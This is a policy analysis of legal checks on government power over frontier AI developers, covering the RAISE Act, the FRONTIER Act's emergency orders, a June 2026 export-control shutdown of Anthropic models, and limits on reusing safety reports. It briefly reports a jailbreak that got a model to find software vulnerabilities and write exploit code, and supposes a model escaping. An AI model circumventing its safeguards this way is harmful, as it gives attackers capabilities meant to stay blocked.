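| "Balanced" chatbot answers about state ballot measures | Goes | Concerns political speech |
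| $1 million for a university's AI safety centre | Goes | Useful, but corrects nothing |
| 300 new jobs in Albany | Goes | Has no connection with safety |

Both violations are on the RAISE Act's closed list. A penalty of $2.5 million is lawful, since the maximum would be $4 million if the missed test counted as a second violation. But according to the equal-treatment record, a competitor paid $200,000 the year before for reporting an incident six days late. The attorney general can justify a higher penalty than that because of the missed test. Under the published criteria, concealment would justify a further increase, but there was no concealment, so the penalty falls to $1.2 million.

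An exclusive-remedy clause stops the consumer team from using section 63(12) to charge the company again for the late report. The families can't sue over that report either, but they keep any claims of their own for injuries to their children. Separate lawyers negotiate the $15 million, which makes it harder for either team to hold back its case to help the other. The attorney general still signs both agreements, so the judge who reviews the safety settlement should receive a list of every other open matter between the state and the company.

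No clause can prevent the company from privately promising to change its chatbot's answers about the ballot measures. But both sides would then have to sign a false statement to the court, and an employee told to change the answers would have something definite to report.

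## Limiting the power to stop a model

An order to stop a model threatens a developer much more than the fines in the state laws do, because a few weeks offline can drive its customers to a competitor. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal government issue such orders. In June 2026 the government used existing export-control law to much the same effect, sending Anthropic a letter that led the company to take two models offline worldwide.

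### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem by phone with someone in the Trump administration, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

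The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script to see when Fable would stop responding, and lost access at 9:59 p.m.

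On June 26 Commerce let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, but kept the controls on Fable. OpenAI was launching GPT-5.6 at about the same time and limited it to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and users regained access from July 1.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Two days later, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'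 triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's later tests cast doubt on the danger. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

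Lawyers at Mayer Brown questioned the legal basis for the controls in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely over the internet was not an export. A bill now before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests it doesn't yet have that power. The lawyers accepted that worries about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the hacking abilities reported for these models, but they knew of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

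Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had also controlled exports of AI models, but that it had generally avoided restricting foreigners inside the United States, because of the effect on American business.

It is still unclear whether Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused and was under export controls within two hours. In its statement on the night of the letter, Anthropic mentioned no refusal and called the affair a misunderstanding. It is also unclear how much influence the government gained over future releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export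 controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### Mission creep or an ill-fitting tool

Congress created export controls to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. Restricting a model that helps people write cyberattacks is reasonably close to that purpose, so the directive does fairly well on the first test for mission creep.

The second test is what purpose the power served in June, and the evidence is mixed. The restrictions ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and after the company made promises about future models. The filter suggests that officials cared about the jailbreak, but fixing it didn't require the promises. Lutnick also said publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5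 And Mythos 5* (2026), although no statute requires a developer to get a model approved before releasing it.

The government may also have had a political motive, because the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic in February in a dispute over military uses of its models. That does not prove that politics drove the government's action, and Amazon's report raised a real safety question for officials to answer.

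On the third test, Congress doesn't seem to have authorised controls on remote access, so Commerce may have claimed a power it never had rather than misused an existing one.

The best explanation on the present evidence is that officials made a hasty safety decision with the wrong tool. The letter restricted a Canadian engineer but not an American criminal, although either could have used the jailbreak. It stopped the criminal only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart. The letter also covered everything Fable did, even though the problem was one kind of request.

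Later events look more like mission creep. Mondaq describes the government's pre-release reviews as voluntary in name but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out that the June settlement applied only to Anthropic's two models, so other developers still face the same threat.

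Michael made that threat openly in October. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), he told the news site The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line if they did not cooperate with the government. He cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent.

"Cooperate" could mean fixing a dangerous flaw, which would be close to the purpose of export controls. It could also mean accepting the Pentagon's contract terms, and using export controls to force a company to do that would redirect them from their purpose. The ambiguity is worse because Michael is also responsible, on the White House's superintelligence task force, for how AI companies report incidents to the government. A company might tell him less if it thinks an honest report could bring another letter like the one in June.

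### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce an explicit power to suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use. An order could apply to the whole model or only to particular users, uses or means of access. Had the Act been law in June, for example, the Secretary could have blocked hacking-related requests until Anthropic installed a better filter. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for an option between those two extremes, which partial orders would provide.

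Before stopping a model, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is ten years away, so "imminent" adds almost nothing on a literal reading. Better wording would be "a catastrophic risk that is likely to materialise before ordinary enforcement could prevent it".

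The rest of the definition would still have made the June action difficult. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help isn't publicly available, and Anthropic's tests suggest that other companies' models already provided it. The Secretary would also have had to show a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

The finding must be in writing, with the facts and main reasons behind it. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them and attach the results. But this part of the bill doesn't require the department to publish any methods, so a Secretary can avoid the requirement by publishing none. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but can overrule that official without telling anyone about the disagreement. The bill should require that the Under Secretary's advice be put in writing and sent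 to Congress with the order.

Every order must state the source of the danger and the conditions for ending the restriction. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also explain how. This is one of the bill's best protections against mission creep, because it puts on record what the developer must do to end enforcement. An official couldn't easily list "change the chatbot's answers about the president" as a condition. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions or the danger has passed, and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it.

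The bill allows two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step, with written reasons, if the danger is too imminent to wait. The bill sets no minimum time for the fix, so an official could allow only 90 minutes, as Commerce did in June. After a provisional order lapses, the Secretary can't issue another against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

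A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order is in force, and only after deciding any hearing the developer requested. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Renewals are unlimited, so a determined Secretary could keep a model offline for years by signing four findings a year.

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard for shutting down a product. The Secretary who issued the order also either decides whether it was justified or chooses the officer who conducts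 the hearing. A developer is therefore unlikely to win unless the government has made an obvious mistake.

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it, which it can do only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

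If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court decides whether the order complied with the act. An official could therefore take a model offline for up to 45 days, perhaps during a competitor's launch, without having to defend the decision to a judge. The June shutdown would have fitted within that limit.

The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. That exception doesn't clearly cover a company that accepts the law as valid but says the Secretary used it to punish the company's speech. A judge might read the exception broadly enough to include such a claim, but it would be safer to add "or that an order was issued in retaliation for the exercise of a constitutional right".

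Four congressional committees, which include members of both parties, get a copy of every order and the reasons for it within three days. Congress also gets a report on all orders at least twice a year. But the Secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so the public might never see the text of a provisional order. The Secretary could also publish provisional orders, under the same redaction rules as final ones.

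A person who deliberately breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years, on top of the daily fines. Few companies would defy an order to test its legality, so early review matters more than it would for a fine.

### Other designs

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) offers several options. An agency could act when it finds one of four violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's conclusion that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to go to court for any remedy and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary restriction, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, whoever made them.

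In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let a judge in Washington halt a model at the Commerce Department's request and would bar every other federal agency or officer from suspending one. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

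Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would help because an order to stop a model is useless if the company can't carry it out. But an official could also order a shutdown for a bad reason, so the law also needs rules on who can give such orders.

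Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. It would require developers to show that they were taking reasonable precautions and allow the Commerce Department to send its own auditors to test products. Negotiators were also debating whether federal courts should have a role in blocking unsafe models, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested that no new law was needed because existing powers were adequate. After June, his position is also an argument against adding limits to those powers through a new statute.

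| Design | What allows a stop | Who decides | When a judge is involved | Main opening for misuse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | After a final order | A provisional order that lapses before any review | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Anthropic's June framework | One of four violations, including an evaluator's finding of serious risk | An agency or a court, depending on the options chosen | Before the stop, or soon after it | Vague violations, such as giving an evaluator too little access | Anthropic |
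| Anthropic's October draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Before the stop | Private threats to go to court | CNA |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No trigger described; developers must maintain shutdown methods | The developer, unless another law allows an order | No role described | Demands to use the switch under other laws | WLRN |
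| Senate talks, September | A model the government considers unsafe | Undecided | Under discussion | The meaning of "reasonable" precautions | Business Standard |

### A real danger and a political order

Two hypothetical cases show how much the choice of design matters. In the first, government scientists discover that a popular model will give anyone who enters a short prompt a working recipe for a dangerous virus. The developer thinks the scientists are wrong and refuses to withdraw the model. In the second, the Secretary of Commerce wants to punish a developer whose chief executive has endorsed the president's opponent. The Secretary's evidence is a jailbreak that reveals only what other models already offer.

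Suppose an outside evaluator needs seven days to test a model, and a judge takes two days to rule on an emergency request and 21 days to decide a full challenge. Suppose also that under Anthropic's June framework, the legislature allows a temporary restriction of 14 days.

| Design | Real danger: when the model stops | Political order: time offline |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, as in June | Day 0 | No fixed limit; 18 days in June |
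| FRONTIER Act | Day 0 | 38 days if the order lapses, 59 if a final order follows |
| Anthropic's June framework | Day 0, or day 7 if the agency must wait for an evaluator | Up to 14 days |
| Anthropic's October draft | Day 2, or as late as day 12 if Commerce must wait for an evaluator | None if the judge refuses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | When the developer agrees | None without a power to order a stop |

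Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can immediately stop a model from giving out the virus recipe by finding that there is no time for notice. The Secretary then has until day 45 to issue a final order. An order issued that day would run until day 135, and the Secretary could renew it if the danger remained. If the developer fixed the model in the first week, the order would have to end.

The same speed helps the Secretary in the political case. The developer asks for a hearing on day 1, and the Secretary uses the full 30 days before upholding the order on day 31. A provisional order can continue for seven days after that decision, so this one lapses on day 38 without review by a judge. If the Secretary issues a final order on day 38 instead, the developer sues that day and wins on day 59.

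Anthropic's October draft nearly reverses these results. The Secretary must persuade a judge before taking the model offline, and the evidence is too weak for that. But in the virus case, the recipe stays available for at least two days. If Commerce has to wait for an evaluator, the delay could be 12 days: seven for testing, three for the report and two for the judge. People could make thousands of copies of the recipe in that time, and a later order wouldn't get them back.

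The September negotiations are too unsettled to estimate their timing. The result under the June framework depends on which options the legislature picks. Forbidding the agency to rely on its own risk assessment would be a mistake in the virus case, where government scientists noticed the danger first.

A late stop in a real emergency is probably worse than a wrongful stop that lasts a few days, because deaths can't be reversed. But even if the Secretary never orders a wrongful stop of 38 days, the threat of one is a powerful bargaining tool, because a developer about to launch a product might agree to almost anything to avoid it.

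A better design would let the Secretary stop a model immediately, but end the order after seven days unless a judge extended it. The virus recipe would still become unavailable the same day, and the politically motivated order would end after a week. However, a judge would have to assess difficult and perhaps classified evidence very quickly, and might reject an order made in good faith because testing was incomplete. The law could allow one more week if the government showed that tests were under way and explained what they might reveal.

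### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Critics thought Anthropic's October draft bill would make it too hard to stop a dangerous model. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but with weaker enforcement and stronger preemption of state laws. He thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone.

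Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and credited the company with proposing more than other leading developers had. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave the government almost no power to write rules and less power to shut down a model. He added that even someone who took safety seriously might accept those limits if they didn't trust the executive branch. A president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse the rulemaking and shutdown powers more easily than anything else in the bill.

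But Bullock's two powers carry different levels of risk. A safety standard that applies to every large developer is hard to aim at one of them, and officials must normally propose it in public first. An emergency order names a single company. A legislature worried about favouritism therefore has more reason to limit emergency orders than rulemaking, but Anthropic's draft cut back both.

A month before Anthropic's draft became public, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups told Senate leaders that the government must set binding safety standards because AI companies can't be trusted to make their own rules (ARI, 2026). They also asked for mandatory, independent evaluations before companies deploy a model, even internally. Under the draft, a developer could release a model unless Commerce persuaded a judge to intervene. The groups' objection to leaving such decisions to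 developers therefore applies to the draft, although their letter doesn't discuss it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion and didn't include everything the company wanted. He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the standard of proof mustn't be so high that nobody could use the power when needed. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. He added that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

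Mowshowitz welcomed that last provision but rejected the comparison. He argued that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also worried that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. But he accepted that officials could abuse the power to take models down, especially by threatening to use it, and wanted companies to be able to challenge an order quickly in court.

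The two sides are closer than they sound. Mowshowitz wants an immediate stop followed by quick review, and Anthropic's June framework includes a temporary restriction that ends unless a court upholds it. The real disagreement is over the October draft, which requires a judge to rule before a model is stopped. The virus case suggests that Mowshowitz is right to put the stop first.

Anthropic is trying to write the limits on its own regulator, so it has an obvious interest in making a stop difficult. It also has direct experience of a stop with no stated evidence and no deadline for ending it. Legislators can judge each proposal by how much it would hinder an honest official. The law should require officials to treat equally capable models alike, which would hinder an honest official very little. It should not require them to wait for an evaluator whom the developer pays, because that could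 delay a stop by days in an emergency and gives a private organisation something close to a veto.

### Whether an exclusive route binds other powers

A careful emergency procedure does little good if officials can bypass it by sending another export-control letter. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its emergency order the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The rule applies even if that risk is not the only reason for the restriction, as long as it is a substantial one. No other law authorises such a restriction unless it expressly refers to this section of the Act, and a developer can ask a court to block one that breaks the rule.

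The clause applies to export controls and procurement powers, but only when officials use them because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also describes it as covering restrictions "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". An official who gives another reason may avoid the clause. The June letter cited national security and the risk of foreign military use, so the clause might not have stopped it.

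Anthropic could have argued that officials' real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack, and Michael's later remarks about a jailbroken model would have supported that argument. But the company would have been telling a court that the government thought its product might kill dozens of people, while telling customers it was safe. The argument would also have failed if officials had feared only ordinary hacking.

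The clause gives officials an incentive to use a pretext, because it restrains candid officials more. An official who says they fear a catastrophe must make findings, explain how the order can end and meet deadlines. An official who cites foreign policy and uses export controls instead can avoid these requirements, and courts have little power to review such controls.

Anthropic's draft appears to have the same problem. The reported text bars other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, the law Anthropic proposed might not prevent another letter like the one in June, which affected Anthropic more than any other company.

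The government has good reasons to keep a powerful model away from a foreign intelligence service, so banning all export controls on AI models would go too far. A narrower rule could address the effect on people in the United States: "No export control on remote access to a frontier model takes effect until the developer has had 14 days to separate permitted from prohibited users." In June, this rule would have given Anthropic time to build a nationality check or challenge the order. If the danger couldn't wait 14 days, the Secretary could issue an emergency order, subject to its limits. The drawback is that foreign users would keep access for two more weeks when the danger is serious but not catastrophic.

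Procurement needs a different rule, because the government must be free not to buy a model it distrusts. Its refusal leaves everyone else free to use the model. The concern is measures that reach beyond the government's own purchases, such as a designation that stops contractors from using a company's products, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The exclusive-means clause would not cover a designation made on some other ground. For any measure that reaches beyond its own purchases, Congress could require the government to name the security flaw behind the measure and end the measure when the company fixes the flaw.

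The clause doesn't apply to state officials. The eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz. A judge would have to approve such an order, so it is much less open to abuse than a letter from Commerce. But it could halt more of a company's work than a federal emergency order, without anyone having to show an imminent catastrophic risk.

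## Limiting document demands and the reuse of safety reports

A demand for documents can stay between an agency and a company's lawyers for years, whereas an order to stop a model becomes public within hours because customers notice. The agency also keeps the documents afterwards. Safety reports describe a developer's worst failures, so they would interest many officials whose work has nothing to do with catastrophes, such as tax inspectors, immigration officers and those preparing lawsuits over chatbots. A legislature can limit both what officials ask for and how they use the answers. The AI laws put some limits on demands but almost none on later use.

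### What officials can see

California's officials mostly wait for companies to report to them. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires only four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Large developers also send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

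SB 53 lets a company black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes, but the company must keep the hidden passages for five years. The law doesn't give any official a right to read those passages. To get them, the attorney general would have to use a general power to subpoena business records. That power covers consumer protection as well as AI safety, so the attorney general could use one subpoena to demand records about both.

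The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds yearly audits from 2028. Auditors can read everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the company may insist that they read on its premises and take no notes. State officials receive only a redacted copy of the audit report. This protects confidential information fairly well, because an outsider checks the documents without the state collecting them. But officials can't easily tell whether the auditor did a good job.

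The FRONTIER Act would give officials much more information. Under the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer that redacts a published document must send the full version to the Under Secretary for AI Security. The licensed verifiers who assess the largest developers have access to records, systems and staff, and the Under Secretary and the US attorney general can then ask for the verifiers' unredacted reports and "supporting materials". Those materials could include a large part of what the verifiers saw. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, but only to check earlier findings, see whether the company has fixed a problem, or monitor a significant change in risk.

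European officials have the deepest access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models, allows access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, up to the level the company's own employees have. The access must suit the evaluation's objectives, but the Commission can make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

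Switching off the logs makes sense because a company that could read the test questions might train its model to pass them. But without the logs, the company may have no way to notice that evaluators spent a week asking about immigration policy instead of nerve agents. The Commission could keep its own sealed log of every session, which a court could open if the company later alleged misuse.

### Limiting the demand itself

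The EU has the best rule on written demands. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request for additional information must be necessary for assessing whether the company complies with the Act. It must also state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. An official who wants a company's emails about a newspaper therefore has to give a written reason, and a false reason is easier to challenge than an unexplained demand.

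The rule limits demands less than it appears to, because the Act covers harm to "society as a whole" and a great deal of information could help to assess such harm. It would work better in an American state law with a closed list of dangers. A legislature could write: "A demand for information must name the catastrophic risk or the duty under this act that it concerns, and may seek only what is needed to assess that risk or duty."

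Suppose a developer reports a model's escape three weeks late. Under that sentence, the attorney general could ask for the activity logs and for staff messages about when the company learned of the escape, but not for the company's correspondence with political donors.

The drawback of limiting document demands is that investigators often don't know what they need until they see it. A company could also stall by disputing a request line by line, so the law should make it hand over whatever it doesn't dispute while the dispute over the rest continues.

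### Secrecy is not a use restriction

A confidentiality rule keeps a report from the public but does not stop the government from using it. A use restriction forbids officials to use information for any purpose other than the one for which they obtained it. American census law provides both protections by keeping each person's answers secret and barring the government from using them for anything except statistics.

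The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act protect most reports from public-records requests, but none of them contains a use restriction.

| Law | Who in government may receive reports | Protection from public-records requests | Limit on later use by the government | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Incident reports: legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate" state agencies. Internal-risk summaries: staff with a specific need to know | Yes | None | California Legislature |
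| New York RAISE Act | Both kinds of report: any government body the office chooses | Yes, with a faulty reference for internal-risk summaries | None | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California, plus redacted audit reports for two state bodies | Yes, with a faulty reference for whistleblowers' reports | None | Illinois General Assembly |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce staff with a specific need to know; state attorneys general who opt in | Verifiers' material only | None | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
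| EU AI Act | The Commission and its experts, under a duty of confidentiality | Business secrets and other confidential information | Each request states a purpose, but no rule ties later use to it | European Commission |

New York has the loosest sharing rule. The text from the New York State Senate lets the new office send reports to "other governmental entities at their discretion", without requiring the recipient to be appropriate, work on AI or be in New York. The clause also covers summaries of internal risks, which may be the most sensitive documents a developer files. California and Illinois leave these summaries out of their sharing clauses. California's officials must also "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they share a report, while New York's office "may consider" them.

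Two small drafting errors could also cause trouble. New York's exemption from public-records requests refers to internal-risk summaries filed under section 1421, but companies file them under section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but its whistleblower protections are in Section 20. A judge would probably read both clauses as the legislatures meant them, but an engineer deciding whether to report an employer shouldn't have to rely on that. Each correction would take one line.

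The FRONTIER Act's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only material from the verification process. Incident reports would depend on the general exemption for confidential business information, which would probably protect much of their content. The larger gap is in the protection of reports sent to state attorneys general who opt in to receive them, because the bill's need-to-know rule binds the Under Secretary but not the attorneys general, and each state has its own public-records law.

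The Commission's new regulation restricts how developers, but not officials, may use documents in the Commission's files. When the Commission prepares to fine a developer, the developer's lawyers can read the file, but they may use the documents only in that case or in related ones under the Act. Since 1962, EU antitrust law has provided that information the Commission collects in an investigation may be used only for the purpose for which it was acquired. The AI Act's confidentiality article contains no such rule. A court might infer one from the duty to state a purpose, but copying the antitrust wording would be simpler.

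None of the American laws sets a date by which the government must destroy the reports it holds. If an office keeps a report for twenty years, several governors will serve in that time. Function creep, Koops's term for step-by-step changes of use, can occur if just one of them finds a new purpose for the report.

### British councils and covert surveillance

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 offers the best measured example of legislators tightening an investigative power after officials used it for petty matters. The act set rules for covert surveillance by police, intelligence agencies and many other public bodies, including local councils. At first, councils could use directed surveillance (secretly watching a particular person outside the home) to prevent or detect any crime, however minor, or disorder.

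In early 2008, officials from Poole Borough Council in southern England followed Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children for about three weeks because they wrongly suspected the family of lying about living in the catchment area of a popular primary school. In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the surveillance was unlawful because it was neither necessary nor for a proper purpose. Other councils had used the same law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, against dog fouling and littering. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 uses by 372 councils over two years.

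Parliament responded with two changes, which took effect in November 2012. Councils now need a magistrate's approval, and they can use directed surveillance only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, apart from a few offences such as selling alcohol or tobacco to children.

The Office of Surveillance Commissioners, which inspected the use of these powers, published the number of directed surveillance authorisations each year. Its reports gave one count for police and other law enforcement agencies and another for councils, government departments and other public bodies. The figures below are rounded.

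| Year to the end of March | Councils, departments and other public bodies | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9,900 | 16,100 |
| 2010 | 8,500 | 15,300 |
| 2014 | 4,400 | 9,700 |
| 2015 | 2,200 | 8,300 |

The new rules probably explain only part of the 78% fall in authorisations outside law enforcement between 2009 and 2015. Police forces, which didn't need a magistrate's approval, also cut their use by 48%. The decline outside law enforcement had also begun before 2012, with a fall of 14% in the year to March 2010, compared with 5% for the police. Bad publicity from Poole and similar cases probably discouraged councils, as did the government's promise in 2010 to restrict them, and deep budget cuts left them with fewer staff for surveillance.

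Part of the fall in the grouped figures came from the Department for Work and Pensions, which used directed surveillance heavily against benefit fraud and was not subject to the 2012 rules. Some councils may also have continued surveillance in minor cases after they could no longer get approval, and this would not appear in the figures. An authorisation protects a council from legal challenge, but the act doesn't make it an offence to watch someone without one.

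The new rules therefore deserve some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. The seriousness threshold was probably more useful for preventing mission creep than the requirement for a magistrate's approval. It removed whole categories of petty cases, and an outsider can check whether an offence meets it by looking up the maximum sentence. A magistrate, by contrast, has to judge each application after hearing only from the council.

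AI laws already set a threshold of seriousness when they define catastrophic risk, but they don't apply it to document demands or information sharing. Extending it to both would add little burden. Requiring a judge's approval would make sense for rare, intrusive demands, such as those for model weights or employees' private messages, but not for routine reports that every developer files.

### Delayed-notice search warrants

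Requiring a judge's approval can't confine a power to a purpose that the statute leaves out. American police normally have to notify people whose property they search. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, lets a judge delay that notice if it might endanger someone or seriously damage the investigation. The act's full title refers to tools to "intercept and obstruct terrorism", but section 213 doesn't limit delayed notice to terrorism cases.

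Investigators have used these warrants mainly in drug cases. The Administrative Office of the US Courts counted 3,970 requests for warrants and extensions in the year to September 2010. Of these, 3,034 (76%) were for drug cases and 37 (about 1%) were for terrorism cases. Three years later there were 11,129 requests, 84% for drug cases and 0.5% for terrorism cases.

Judges approved the drug searches because section 213 covers searches for evidence of any federal crime. Congress never limited it to terrorism, and appeals courts had already approved delayed notice in drug cases in the 1980s. On the third test for mission creep, the legislature authorised this use from the start. Critics often cite these figures as proof that an anti-terrorism power has spread to ordinary crime, but the figures instead show a gap between how politicians presented the law and what they wrote.

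The sharing clauses in the AI laws could produce the same surprise. If the clause on sharing reports doesn't mention catastrophic risk, a tax agency that receives a report can argue that the legislature left the agency free to use it, even if the law's title refers to catastrophic risk and every speech in its favour mentioned bioweapons.

### Singapore's contact-tracing data

An official promise is even weaker than a title. Singapore launched TraceTogether, a Covid-19 contact-tracing app, in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, and the government promised to use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had joined, partly because the government planned to require the app or an equivalent token for entry to many public places.

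On January 4, 2021, a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand information for any criminal investigation. The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day. Police had already used the data in a murder inquiry. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, admitted that he hadn't thought of the code when he gave his earlier assurance.

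Officials don't seem to have planned this. A general power older than the app applied to the new data because nobody had written an exception into law.

After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that overrode the code. It limited use of the data to contact tracing and investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. An official who misused the data could face a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. Police use within those limits was no longer mission creep, because parliament had openly approved it, but people had joined the scheme under a different promise.

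California has the same weakness. SB 53 leaves other laws in force, including those that let state agencies demand records. Even if the Office of Emergency Services promised developers that it would use their reports only for safety, another agency might subpoena the reports and use them for something else. The statute itself has to restrict how the reports are used and expressly override other laws.

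### Protection for cyber-incident reports

Congress has strictly limited how federal agencies may use a very similar kind of report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in sectors such as energy, water and health care to tell the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious cyberattack within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. Agencies may use the reports only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, preventing death or serious economic harm, protecting children from serious threats, and prosecuting the crimes involved.

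Regulators at every level of government also may not use information they obtained solely through these reports to regulate or punish the company that filed them. This limit doesn't apply to a regulator that lets companies report to CISA instead of reporting separately to the regulator. A plaintiff can't use the report itself as evidence in court either. But the underlying facts aren't protected, so a regulator that learns of the same breach from a customer can investigate it.

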